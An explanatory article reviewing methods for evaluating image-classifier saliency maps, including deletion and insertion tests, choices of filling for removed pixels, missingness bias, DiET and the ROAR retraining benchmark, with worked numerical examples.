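# Judging saliency maps by outside standards: distractor distributions, trained evaluators, annotations and human studies

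## What a saliency map claims and why it is hard to check

A saliency map is a set of scores that should show how much each part of an input mattered to a neural network's output. The network is usually an image classifier, which takes a photograph and returns a probability for every label on a fixed list. Laid over the photograph as a heat map, the scores are meant to explain why the network gave its label. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave a photograph of several sheep to ResNet50, a widely used classifier, and the network reported a cow among them. Their map for the label "cow" was brightest over the one black sheep, and they suspected that the training photographs had included too few black sheep.

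Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute the pixel scores. A gradient method gives each pixel the derivative of the label's score with respect to that pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes for a very small change in the pixel. Integrated gradients averages that derivative over images that change in equal steps from a reference image, often plain black, to the real photograph. It then multiplies the average by the pixel's difference from the reference. A mask-based method hides parts of the photograph and scores pixels by how the output changes. RISE, for instance, hides random regions many times and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the network gave to the label under that mask.

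These methods can assign very different scores to the same feature. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the example of a one-variable function, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), evaluated at x = 1 with a reference of 0. The single feature accounts for the whole rise in f, from 0 to about 0.993. Integrated gradients returns the full 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034 because the curve has flattened by then. The methods also often disagree on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

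### The missing ground truth

Two saliency maps can't be compared with a correct one to see which is better. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that there is no ground truth, and that anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call this circularity the "paradox of explanation evaluation".

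The circularity remains even for an engineer who has the network's weights and can repeat every step of the arithmetic from pixels to probability. Pixels interact across many layers, and no step assigns each pixel a share of the result. Reducing the arithmetic to one number per pixel requires choosing a rule, and any such rule is another saliency method that also needs checking.

Looking at the photograph does not show whether a map is correct either. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. An annotator draws a box around the car, and a map scores higher for marking pixels inside the box. If the network used the road as evidence for "car", a map that marks the road is correct but scores lower. A network might likewise recognise cows by the grass they stand on.

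### The deletion and insertion tests

Petsiuk and colleagues therefore proposed two tests that don't involve people. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores on the map, highest first, and records the label's probability after each step. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall fast, so a small area under the probability curve is good. The insertion test starts with all pixels removed and restores them in the same order. The probability should then rise fast, so a large area is good.

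Suppose a network labels a photograph "heron" with probability 0.90. The photograph has four patches: head, body, reeds and sky. Map A ranks them in that order. Map B puts the reeds first, then head, body and sky. Removing a patch means painting it grey.

| Patches removed or restored | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B | Insertion, map A | Insertion, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
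| 1 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The mean of each column approximates the area under the curve. Map A has the lower deletion score and the higher insertion score, so it does better on both tests. This suggests that the network relied more on the bird than on the reeds.

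In the first step of map A's deletion column, painting the head grey lowers the probability of "heron" from 0.90 to 0.60. This may be because the head was evidence for "heron" and is now hidden. It may also be because a photograph of a bird with a hard-edged grey rectangle in place of its head is unlike anything in the training data, so training did not constrain the network's output for such an image. This difference between the inputs a network learned from and the altered inputs it is tested on is called distribution shift. In a classifier whose probabilities must add up to one, "heron" can also lose probability because the grey shape has become evidence for another label. Petsiuk and colleagues note, for example, that pasting an oval region onto a plain canvas may lead the classifier to predict a balloon.

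Greying only a patch of sky provides a partial control. It lowers the invented probability only from 0.90 to 0.88, so a grey patch doesn't always cause a large drop. But a grey rectangle across a bird may be much stranger than one in a blank sky, and the control cannot separate the effect of that strangeness from the effect of losing the head.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled dataset, with a constant value. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.53 per cent, so the remaining pixels still held plenty of information, and most of the drop came from the images being unlike those the original network was trained on. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), however, remark in a footnote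 to *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* that trained networks continue to work fine on masked images in practice. Both could be true, because Hooker and colleagues removed pixels at random, which breaks up every edge and texture, whereas many masks leave whole regions intact.

The problem also affects the insertion test more than the deletion test. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured how far each altered image lay from ordinary ones in the network's internal representation. They found that 80 per cent of the insertion score accumulates on images far outside the normal range, while 80 per cent of the deletion score accumulates on images still close to it. This is because the insertion test starts with an image made entirely of replacement content. That image is not neutral either, since the network confidently assigned it a class for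 most of the replacements they tried.

A rising probability can also mislead. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, built maps by optimising the insertion score directly, and these maps achieved the highest insertion scores in their comparison. They then identified the internal channels that had supported the network's prediction on the unaltered photograph, switched those channels off, and ran the insertion test again. About 79 to 82 per cent of the score remained. The same optimisation could also produce the target label from an all-black image. So the pixels these maps ranked highest did control the output, but largely through channels that had not supported the original prediction, which a saliency map is supposed to explain.

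### Faithfulness and plausibility

The tests try to measure faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper is about networks that process text, but the distinction applies directly to images. A network might learn to recognize herons from photographs in which they nearly always stand among reeds, and come to depend on the reeds. A map that highlights the reeds would then be faithful but look like a mistake, while a neat outline of the heron would be plausible but unfaithful.

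Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with one that is faithful to the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but inaccurate explanation may be the worst outcome there, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. They also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful. An explanation approximates what the model did and so loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input where the explanation and the model differ. They would rather treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, with some way to decide when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

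The definition treats faithfulness as a matter of degree but gives no scale for measuring it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness is a shared requirement that is not fully specified. They compare three published measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the selected features are removed, sufficiency is the drop when only those features remain, and infidelity is the squared error when the map's scores are used to predict how the output will change. They prove that for any two of these measures, there are cases in which the two rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

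The heron shows how this happens. Let map C rank the body first, then head, reeds and sky. Suppose that greying the body leaves a probability of 0.47, compared with 0.60 for greying the head, but that showing the body alone on a grey canvas gives only 0.28, compared with 0.45 for the head alone. The remaining steps are the same as map A's. Map C then scores 0.31 on deletion, which is better than map A's 0.33, but 0.58 on insertion, which is worse than map A's 0.61. Distribution shift does not cause this reversal, which would remain even if grey were a perfectly neutral filling. The head alone gives a higher probability than the body alone, but removing the body lowers the probability more than removing the head, and the phrase "what the network used" does not specify which of those facts should count for more.

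### Evidence from inside and outside

Gupta and colleagues sort evaluations by what they require. An intrinsic evaluation uses only the network, the dataset and the map. An extrinsic evaluation also needs something else, such as a newly trained network, human judgements or annotated answers. The deletion and insertion tests are intrinsic in their usual form, as are the completeness and soundness conditions that Gupta and colleagues propose. They favour intrinsic evaluation because what looks to a human like a meaningless artefact in a map may be relevant to the network's decision.

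Evaluators have tried to get around the missing ground truth with five kinds of outside help. Some fill in the removed pixels with content that is meant to look believable but carry no information about the label. Others train new networks on masked images, so that such images are familiar to the network and a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information. A third approach uses human annotations, such as boxes around objects or highlighted words, as an independent guide to where the evidence lies. In a fourth, experimenters plant a telltale feature in the training data and confirm that the network uses it, to create a case in which they know what the network relies on. Finally, some evaluators run studies with human participants to measure whether a map helps people, for instance to predict the network's output.

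Jacovi and Goldberg would reject some of these as tests of faithfulness. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. They add that human labels reflect people's expectations of what the model ought to do, and that better performance by users may show only that convincing explanations tend to accompany correct outputs. They do list forward simulation, in which people try to predict the model's decision using the explanation, among the existing ways to test whether an explanation matches the model's decisions, and they don't raise these objections to it.

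Replacement content is a borderline case, because the same deletion test can use either intrinsic or outside content. Gupta and colleagues name grey and blurred fillings as intrinsic. Their own method for finding masks fills the hidden region with pixels from a random training image, which also counts as intrinsic because it comes from the dataset. They do not classify generative models by name, but their definition puts a model that paints in the missing region outside, because it is a separately trained network. Such a model also uses what it has learned about pictures in general. Given a picture of a heron with the head blanked out, a good model may well paint a head, and the result would look natural but restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove.

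## What to put in place of removed pixels

A deletion test needs a rule for filling the gap that a removed pixel leaves. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, write the altered image as a composite:

x_s = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ q

Here x is the photograph, m is a mask with a 1 for each pixel kept and a 0 for each pixel removed, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The filling q is drawn from a distribution Q, which Bhalla and colleagues call the counterfactual distribution. Ideally Q would match the distractor distribution, which describes the parts of real images that carry no information about the label. With a grey filling, every draw from Q is the same uniformly grey image. If the mask removes the heron's head, the composite shows grey there and the photograph everywhere else.

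Bhalla and colleagues require Q to be independent of the photograph and its label. This excludes blurred copies of the photograph and anything a generative model fills in from the remaining pixels. The formula still describes composites made with these replacements, but q then depends on x and can put evidence from the photograph back into the removed region.

### Grey, blurred and borrowed pixels

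Filling removed pixels with a constant colour assumes that the network treats that colour as missing content. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) attribute the popularity of black to the idea that inputs near zero are neutral in a simple model. They object that the choice is still arbitrary when only part of the image is black or when the model has bias terms. The argument for grey is that it is the average colour of the training set and so favours no particular label. But a block of that colour does not look like a typical image, and its edges trace the outline of whatever it covers.

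Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured how recognisable an object remains after different fillings. They took 1,000 photographs of birds, located each bird with a segmentation network, and filled in its outline. An Inception-v3 classifier named 92.3 per cent of the original photographs correctly. It named 26.4 per cent correctly after they blurred the bird, 13.3 per cent after they greyed it out, 8.9 per cent after a generative model painted over it and 4.4 per cent after they replaced it with random noise. In their introduction they describe blurred and greyed birds as three times more recognisable than painted-over ones, which is right for blur, but the ratio for grey is about 1.5.

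Accuracy falls both when evidence disappears and when strange pixels confuse the classifier. This experiment can't separate the two effects, so the low figure for noise doesn't show that noise is the best filling. The 8.9 per cent isn't necessarily an error, since a marsh is some evidence for a marsh bird.

Blurring a region removes the evidence in it only if that evidence lies in fine detail, because colour and rough shape survive. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 whole photographs, the classifier still gave the target label an average probability of 0.32. A region can therefore look unimportant in a blur test only because its blurred version still contains enough evidence for the classifier.

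Replacing a region with grey can make it look more important than it is. Agarwal and Nguyen examined the composites produced by LIME, a mask-based method that greys out random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the network's responses. The network labelled about 20.5 per cent of these composites as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom), three of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. In one photograph of a freight car, greying out part of the car lowered the probability of the correct label from 0.832 to 0.391, while greying out areas of the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003.

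Filling the gap with pixels from a random training photograph avoids the blank blocks, but it relies on the new fragment carrying no evidence that matters. The fragment has natural colours and textures, and if 1,000 labels are equally common, it comes from a picture with the same label about once in a thousand draws. However, a visible seam remains, and a strip of fur where the heron's head was may be evidence for a dog. Averaging over many draws spreads such evidence across many labels but doesn't remove the seams. Gupta and colleagues compared this filling with grey and use it in their own method.

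Evaluators still replace removed pixels with grey, as *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) does for its deletion curves by using the mean of each colour channel. It also runs a second test with noisy linear imputation, which estimates the missing pixels from their neighbours and adds a little noise. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, warns that results depend on the replacement values, the size of the removed pieces, and whether the evaluator tracks the predicted class or the correct one.

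### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for errors that a network makes because of the filling, not because of what it hides. They compared a ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so an experimenter can delete a patch's token without any filling. A ResNet needs a complete grid of pixels because it slides filters across the image, so Jain and colleagues painted the removed patches black for that network.

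As Jain and colleagues blacked out more patches of each image, the ResNet's labels increasingly fell into a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its label often changed even when they removed the least salient patches first. They also used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, to measure how close each new label was to the original. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new labels were mostly irrelevant to the photograph. The transformer kept its original label for much longer, and when it did switch, the new label was usually related.

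The ResNet still failed when Jain and colleagues removed whole patches and, in another experiment, irregular regions that follow the contours of the image. The collapse in accuracy that Hooker and colleagues saw may therefore not be due only to removing scattered pixels. Gupta and colleagues think networks cope well with masked images, and they may be right about masks that hide one large region, because the bias shrank for very large patches.

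Changing the colour did not help, as the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel all gave results close to those for black. Blur reduced the bias without removing it, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell the label of a fully blurred photograph by eye.

To see how the bias affects saliency maps, they then ran LIME on the ResNet with eight filling colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The maps agreed little more than random maps would. Next they removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the label changed, using four maps for each network: its own LIME map, one from a copy of the network trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random map. On the ResNet, the label changed at about the same rate with all four maps, so the test could not distinguish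 an explanation from a random ranking. On the transformer, the label changed fastest with the network's own map and next fastest with the retrained copy's map, while removing the patches ranked highest by the ResNet's map or the random map had little effect.

After Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on images with half the patches blacked out, its own map came out ahead there too. This supports their diagnosis, but LIME also works by blacking out patches, so retraining improved both the maps and the test. The result therefore does not show how much of the earlier failure came from each. Retraining the transformer with missing tokens changed little, which suggests that it already handled them well.

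The transformer's advantage comes partly from its architecture. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches instead of deleting their tokens, the transformer did worse, but still much better than the ResNet. Deleting tokens works only for networks that accept an incomplete image. The remaining tokens also keep their positions, so the shape of the gap can still carry information about the label, a problem known as mask leakage.

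### Painting the gap

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, proposed filling the gap with content that could plausibly have been there. They treat the removed pixels as unknown and average the network's output over the possibilities:

p(label | kept pixels) = average of p(label | kept pixels, filling), over fillings drawn given the kept pixels

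A generative model fills in the removed pixels. The method assumes that the generator produces each possible filling about as often as it occurs in real photographs with the same surroundings. Chang and colleagues accept that the generator's quality limits the method, and they expect this limit to ease as generators improve.

Better generators will produce more natural composites, but they will still redraw the removed object. In real photographs nearly every heron's body has a heron's head on it, so a perfect generator repaints a missing head nearly every time. The probability of "heron" then barely changes, and the test scores the head as unimportant even if the network relies on it heavily. The average correctly measures how much the head adds to what the body already implies, but it doesn't show which pixels the network used.

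Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs, filled the gaps in several ways, and recorded the probability of the correct label. Two generative models restored that probability better than grey, blur or random colour did. The team reasonably counted this as success, because losing random pixels should not remove the object. But a deletion test removes the pixels that a saliency map ranks as the best evidence, so a fill that restores the probability hides the effect the test is meant to measure.

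A deletion test that fills in removed pixels with a generator can also be biased towards saliency maps built with the same generator. Chang and colleagues built maps with several fillings and ran a deletion test with their strongest generator, and the maps built with that generator scored best. They acknowledge that these maps may be better suited to the test, but reply that maps built with other generative fillings, including a simple average of the surrounding pixels, also beat those built with grey, blur or random colour.

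Agarwal and Nguyen avoided that overlap by putting a generative model, DeepFill, into three mask-based methods and scoring the maps with a deletion test that used a constant filling. Lower scores are better on this test. With DeepFill, the score fell from 0.200 to 0.177 for a method that slides a patch across the image, from 0.136 to 0.117 for LIME, and from 0.153 to 0.131 for a method that optimises a mask. Random maps scored 0.208. This is better evidence that painted fillings make better maps, although the constant filling in the test has the faults already described.

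They also found a bias that came from training the generator, DeepFill, to complete scenes with holes in them. When they removed a bird, DeepFill filled the gap with believable background, but when they kept the bird and removed everything else, it added feathers and beaks to the background. This bias probably affects the insertion test most, because that test gives the generator almost nothing to work from at the start. Inpainting may therefore help the insertion test least, even though Picard and colleagues found that test more exposed to distribution shift than the deletion test.

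### Tests with diffusion models

Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, now fill in missing pixels far more convincingly than the generators of 2018. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) compared four inpainting models for testing a network that detects seals. LaMa and FLUX.1-dev often left unrealistic or incomplete fillings, and the quality of SDXL's varied. The researchers chose Stable Diffusion after looking at the results, then ran the detector on the repainted images and recorded how far its confidence fell and how often it no longer found any seal. Choosing a generator by eye ensures that the fillings look right to people, but they can still contain features to which the detector responds.

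Instead of neutral content, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion to paint the classifier's second most probable label into the region that the map ranks highest. If the second choice for the heron is "crane", Stable Diffusion is prompted with "crane" and repaints, say, the head. If the map is good, this change should be enough to turn the classifier's label into "crane". A change to some third label, such as "jigsaw puzzle", counts as a failure, so that accidental effects of the painting don't improve the map's score.

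If the label does change as intended, the map gets a score between 0 and 1. To calculate it, Cohen and colleagues use the same saliency method to make a new map for "crane" on the repainted image. The score is the share of that map's top pixels that lie either in the repainted region or among the top pixels for "crane" in the original photograph, so the standard for judging the method depends partly on the method's own output.

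In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the older fillings often failed to separate real maps from random ones. Pixel deletion failed on all four networks they tried, and grey failed on all three convolutional networks. The filling also affected which method ranked first. On the convolutional networks, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranked first with deletion, blur and grey. In the painting test, the top method was either Grad-CAM, which produces broad, smooth regions, or FullGrad. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the scattered pixels of SmoothGrad's maps cause more distribution shift under the older fillings.

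Some of the advantage of smooth maps may also come from how Stable Diffusion fills gaps. Cohen and colleagues say it handles isolated pixels badly, so they work with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Even then, a compact region gives the model more room to paint a crane than scattered patches do. Cohen and colleagues also leave out photographs whose second label Stable Diffusion cannot draw reliably, and they remove at most half the image because the model often just adds a new object when the gaps are larger.

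In a user study, their ranking agreed with people's preferences more closely than the older rankings did. They take this as a sign that the test captures both faithfulness and plausibility, but agreement with people is direct evidence only of plausibility.

### A worked example with two numbers

We can calculate how far a model's output should fall when part of its input is removed if the input is two numbers, but not if it is a photograph. Let z be the quantity to predict and e a nuisance variable, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The input has two parts, x1 = z + e and x2 = e, and the model outputs x1 − x2, which equals z. We can remove x2 and fill the gap in three ways.

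| Filling for x2 | Output | Variance of output | Correlation with z | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original input) | z | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Its mean, 0 | z + e | 2 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Independent draw e′ | z + e − e′ | 3 | 0.58 | 2 |
| Draw conditional on x1 | (z + e)/2 − u | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

Filling with the mean corresponds to using grey, an independent draw to using a random training image, and a conditional draw to using a perfect generative model. The conditional draw samples e given x1. Since z and e contribute equally to their sum x1, e then has mean x1/2 and variance 1/2. The filling is therefore x1/2 + u, where u is fresh noise with variance 1/2, and the output is x1/2 − u.

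Each correlation is the covariance of the output with z divided by the output's standard deviation, because z has a standard deviation of 1. The covariance is 1 for both the mean and the independent draw, so their correlations are 1/√2 and 1/√3, respectively. For the conditional draw, the covariance is 1/2 and the variance is 1, so the correlation is 0.50.

Losing x2 makes the fall from 1 to 0.71 unavoidable, because no prediction from x1 alone can correlate with z more strongly than that. The further falls come from the randomness of the fillings. If the evaluator averages the output over many draws, as Chang and colleagues' formula requires, the correlation returns to 0.71 for both random fillings.

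The conditional draw is the only one of the three fillings that causes no distribution shift, since the pair (x1, filling) has exactly the same distribution as a real input. Yet it gives the lowest correlation. By mean squared error it ties with the mean and beats the independent draw, so even here the ranking of the fillings depends on the metric. The mean does well because the model is linear, so a constant can't make it behave in unfamiliar ways. Deep networks are not linear, and a grey block can make one classify a bird as a jigsaw puzzle.

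### Two meanings of "distractor"

Two definitions of a distractor are in use, and they classify x2 differently. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) splits the input into a sum, x = s + d. The signal s is the part that varies with the target, and the distractor d contains no information about the target. In the example, s = (z, 0) and d = (e, e), so x2 is pure distractor.

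Kindermans and colleagues use data of this kind to show why a model's weights can mislead. To recover z, the weights must be (1, −1) so that they cancel the distractor. If the distractor entered x2 at double strength, the right weights would be (1, −0.5), even though the signal had not changed. The weights therefore show how to extract the signal, not where it is. In VGG-16, a deep image classifier, they found that a direction learned from data captured more of the information in each neuron's input than the neuron's own weights did. They conclude that deep networks also use much of their weight to cancel distractors.

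If z = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the input is (0.6, 0.1). Multiplying each input by its weight gives scores of 0.6 and −0.1, as does integrated gradients with a reference of zero. Kindermans and colleagues would multiply the weights by the signal alone, which gives 0.5 and 0. In *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020) use the same two kinds of input in a stress test. They hold that x2 should receive a score of zero because it contains only noise, and they fault integrated gradients for giving it a nonzero score.

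Giving x2 a score of zero is a good answer if the question is where information about z enters the data. It is wrong as an account of what the model used, because the model subtracts x2 every time and predicts worse without it. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's reasoning, and by that standard x2 should get a nonzero score.

Bhalla and colleagues divide the input by pixels instead. Each pixel belongs wholly to the signal or wholly to the distractor, and a mask m marks the signal. The mask has to meet three conditions, in which y is the label:

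- The signal is enough to predict the label as well as the whole input does: p(y | m ⊙ x) = p(y | x).
- The distractor on its own is uninformative: p(y | (1 − m) ⊙ x) = p(y).
- No smaller mask satisfies both of these equations.

In the two-number example, suppose the label is whether z is positive. A mask that keeps only x1 fails, because x1 = 0.1 could come from z = 0.5 and e = −0.4, or from z = −0.4 and e = 0.5. A mask that keeps only x2 also fails, because e is unrelated to z. The smallest mask that works keeps both, so x2 belongs to the signal even though it is uninformative on its own. Statisticians call this kind of variable a suppressor, and experimenters have planted suppressors in test data to see which methods highlight them. An evaluator following Kindermans and colleagues would mark a map down for highlighting x2, while one following Bhalla and colleagues would mark it down for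 omitting x2.

### The best filling, in theory

Bhalla and colleagues propose the signal mask as the missing ground truth. Their saliency map is the smallest mask that keeps a network's output nearly unchanged, on average, when the pixels outside it are replaced with draws from a counterfactual distribution Q. A poor replacement itself disturbs the output, so the mask must grow to keep more of the photograph. They call a network Q-robust if no other distribution would give smaller masks on average over the dataset.

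Their theorem states that such maps recover the signal mask exactly under three premises. The network must be Bayes-optimal, meaning that it returns the true probability of every label given the image. It must also be Q-robust, and the signal must be non-redundant, meaning that allowing an informative distractor would not make a smaller mask possible.

The proof starts with the ideal filling, which comes from the true distribution of distractors. A composite made this way should look like a real input, so a Bayes-optimal network gives it correct probabilities. The smallest mask that preserves the output then keeps exactly the pixels needed to predict the label, which are the signal. If the network is Q-robust for some other filling Q, the masks from Q are by definition at least as small as those from the ideal filling, and Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the two sets of masks must be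 the same. In this sense the true distractor distribution is the best filling, and a network can be made to behave as though any chosen filling were the best.

The premises are demanding. The network must be Bayes-optimal because the signal mask describes which pixels are informative in the dataset, and only a network that uses all the available evidence is sure to match it. If reeds help to predict "heron", they belong to the signal even when a particular network ignores them. Bhalla and colleagues expect highly accurate networks to nearly match the mask, but a network can reach high accuracy using the bird alone.

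Non-redundancy is implausible for photographs. If a heron's head and body are each enough to identify it with certainty, a mask containing only the head would treat the body as distractor, even though the body is informative. The signal mask therefore has to include both, while the smallest mask that preserves the output includes only one.

The proof also seems to need the distractor to fit any signal it might be combined with, which the definition does not guarantee. Otherwise, the ideal composite would not look real. A distractor that is independent of the label can still depend on the rest of the picture. For example, the heron and the sky behind it are both in evening light, so combining the heron with a midday sky from another photograph would produce a composite unlike any real picture.

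### Changing the network to suit the filling

Nobody knows the true distractor distribution for real photographs, and searching through all possible distributions is impractical. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fix a simple filling and change the network until it tolerates that filling. They call the method distractor erasure tuning, or DiET. It starts with a copy of the original network and a mask for each training image that keeps every pixel, and then repeats three steps:

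1. Adjust the masks so that they keep fewer pixels while the copy's output on the composite stays close to its output on the full image.
2. Round each mask to zeros and ones, keeping fewer pixels in each round.
3. Train the copy to give the same output on composites as on full images, and to match the original network on full images.

They fill the removed pixels with a single uniform colour per image, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the dataset's average. Varying the spread of that distribution made little difference in their tests on digits.

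They tested DiET on images in which they had placed the signal themselves. In one set, each chest X-ray labelled normal contained a small, barely visible patch of noise. When they moved the patches to the pneumonia images, the original network's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero, so it had relied on the patches alone. They scored each map by dividing the area it shared with the patch by the total area the two covered. DiET scored 0.82, FullGrad 0.53, and three other gradient methods less than 0.05. On handwritten digits with added clutter, DiET scored 0.46, FullGrad 0.39, and a B-cos network, whose design makes its own scores readable, 0.47.

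They also greyed out the known distractor on the digits and measured the change in each network's output. It averaged 0.107 for the original network and 0.027 for the tuned copy, so tuning made the network less sensitive to the filling. DiET needs the network's weights and training data, although 1,500 unlabelled images were enough to come close to the full result on the digits.

The tuned copy is a different network from the one that needed explaining. To address this, Bhalla and colleagues compared the two networks' predictions, which agreed on at least 99.5 per cent of full images in all three of their datasets. But two networks can give the same label using different parts of the image, and DiET's training pushes the copy towards such a difference. It trains the copy to give the same output when everything outside the mask is removed. If the original network used both the heron and the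 reeds, and the heron alone is enough for the label, the copy can learn to do without the reeds. Its map would then leave out evidence that the original network used.

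## Retraining the network on altered images

DiET adjusts a copy of the network until it tolerates a chosen filling. Hooker and colleagues had earlier gone further and trained entirely new networks on the altered images, in a test they call RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. Retraining makes the gaps familiar, so any lost accuracy should reflect lost evidence. The test has five steps:

1. Train a network on ordinary images and compute a saliency map for every training image and every test image.
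2. Rank the pixels of each image by their scores.
3. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels with the average value of each colour channel, in training and test images alike. Hooker and colleagues did this for shares of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent.
4. For each share, train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average the result over five separate trainings.

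The further the accuracy falls, the better the method that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues also ran two controls that don't use the network. One ranks pixels at random, and the other, a Sobel filter, ranks them by how sharply the brightness changes. If a method can't beat these controls, the test gives no evidence that its maps reveal anything about the network. ROAR measures accuracy over a whole test set, so it can compare methods but can't establish whether the map of a particular photograph is right.

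### A trial with sixteen features

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data in which they knew the informative features. Each example has 16 features, given by

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label is whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only those four features carry information about the label. The vector d mixes one nuisance variable, η, into all 16 features, and ε adds a little noise. They fitted a linear model by least squares and removed features in three orders: the true order of importance, a random order and the true order reversed.

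The reversed order is the worst possible ranking, since the first 12 features it removes are uninformative. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, so a useless ranking would have passed an ordinary deletion test. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75 per cent of the features had been removed and the informative ones began to go.

The formula suggests a less favorable reading of this success. The nuisance η enters each feature about ten times as strongly as z does, so a least-squares model will generally put weight on the 12 uninformative features to cancel it, just as the model in the two-number example subtracted x2. The original model did use those features, and its accuracy fell quickly because removing them broke the cancellation. The retrained model loses nothing because it can cancel η with the four remaining features. ROAR gave the intended answer here, but that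 answer was about where the data hold information on the label, which can differ from what a given network used. Most of the objections to ROAR stem from this difference.

### Which methods beat random removal

The main experiments used ResNet-50 networks on three datasets: ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species). Removing pixels at random did little harm to accuracy. On ImageNet, retrained networks reached 72.65 per cent with a tenth of the pixels removed, 69.13 per cent with half removed and 63.53 per cent with nine tenths removed.

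Hooker and colleagues tested three basic methods of making maps, which were plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each layer on the way back to the pixels. They also applied SmoothGrad to each method, using 15 noisy copies of every image, and tried two variants of it. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance at each pixel. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, after retraining without the top-ranked 90 per cent of pixels, where lower accuracy indicates a better method.

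| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Sobel filter | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| Clean images | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |

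All three basic methods did worse than random. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every level of removal, but in their full results guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets when only 10 per cent of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad helped little. On Birdsnap, when SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients was used to choose which 90 per cent of the pixels to remove, accuracy was still 64.5 per cent, almost as high as on clean photographs.

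SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random removal by a wide margin on every dataset. The two methods are similar because VarGrad's variance equals SmoothGrad-Squared's mean of squares minus the square of the mean, and the mean was often small. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why the two worked so well, but they noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

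### What the test costs

Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of ranking pixels. They tested each at 5 levels of removal on 3 datasets, with 5 runs each, which required 18 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 1,350 trainings. They also ran the opposite test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest, which doubled the total to 2,700. A third of the trainings used ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images.

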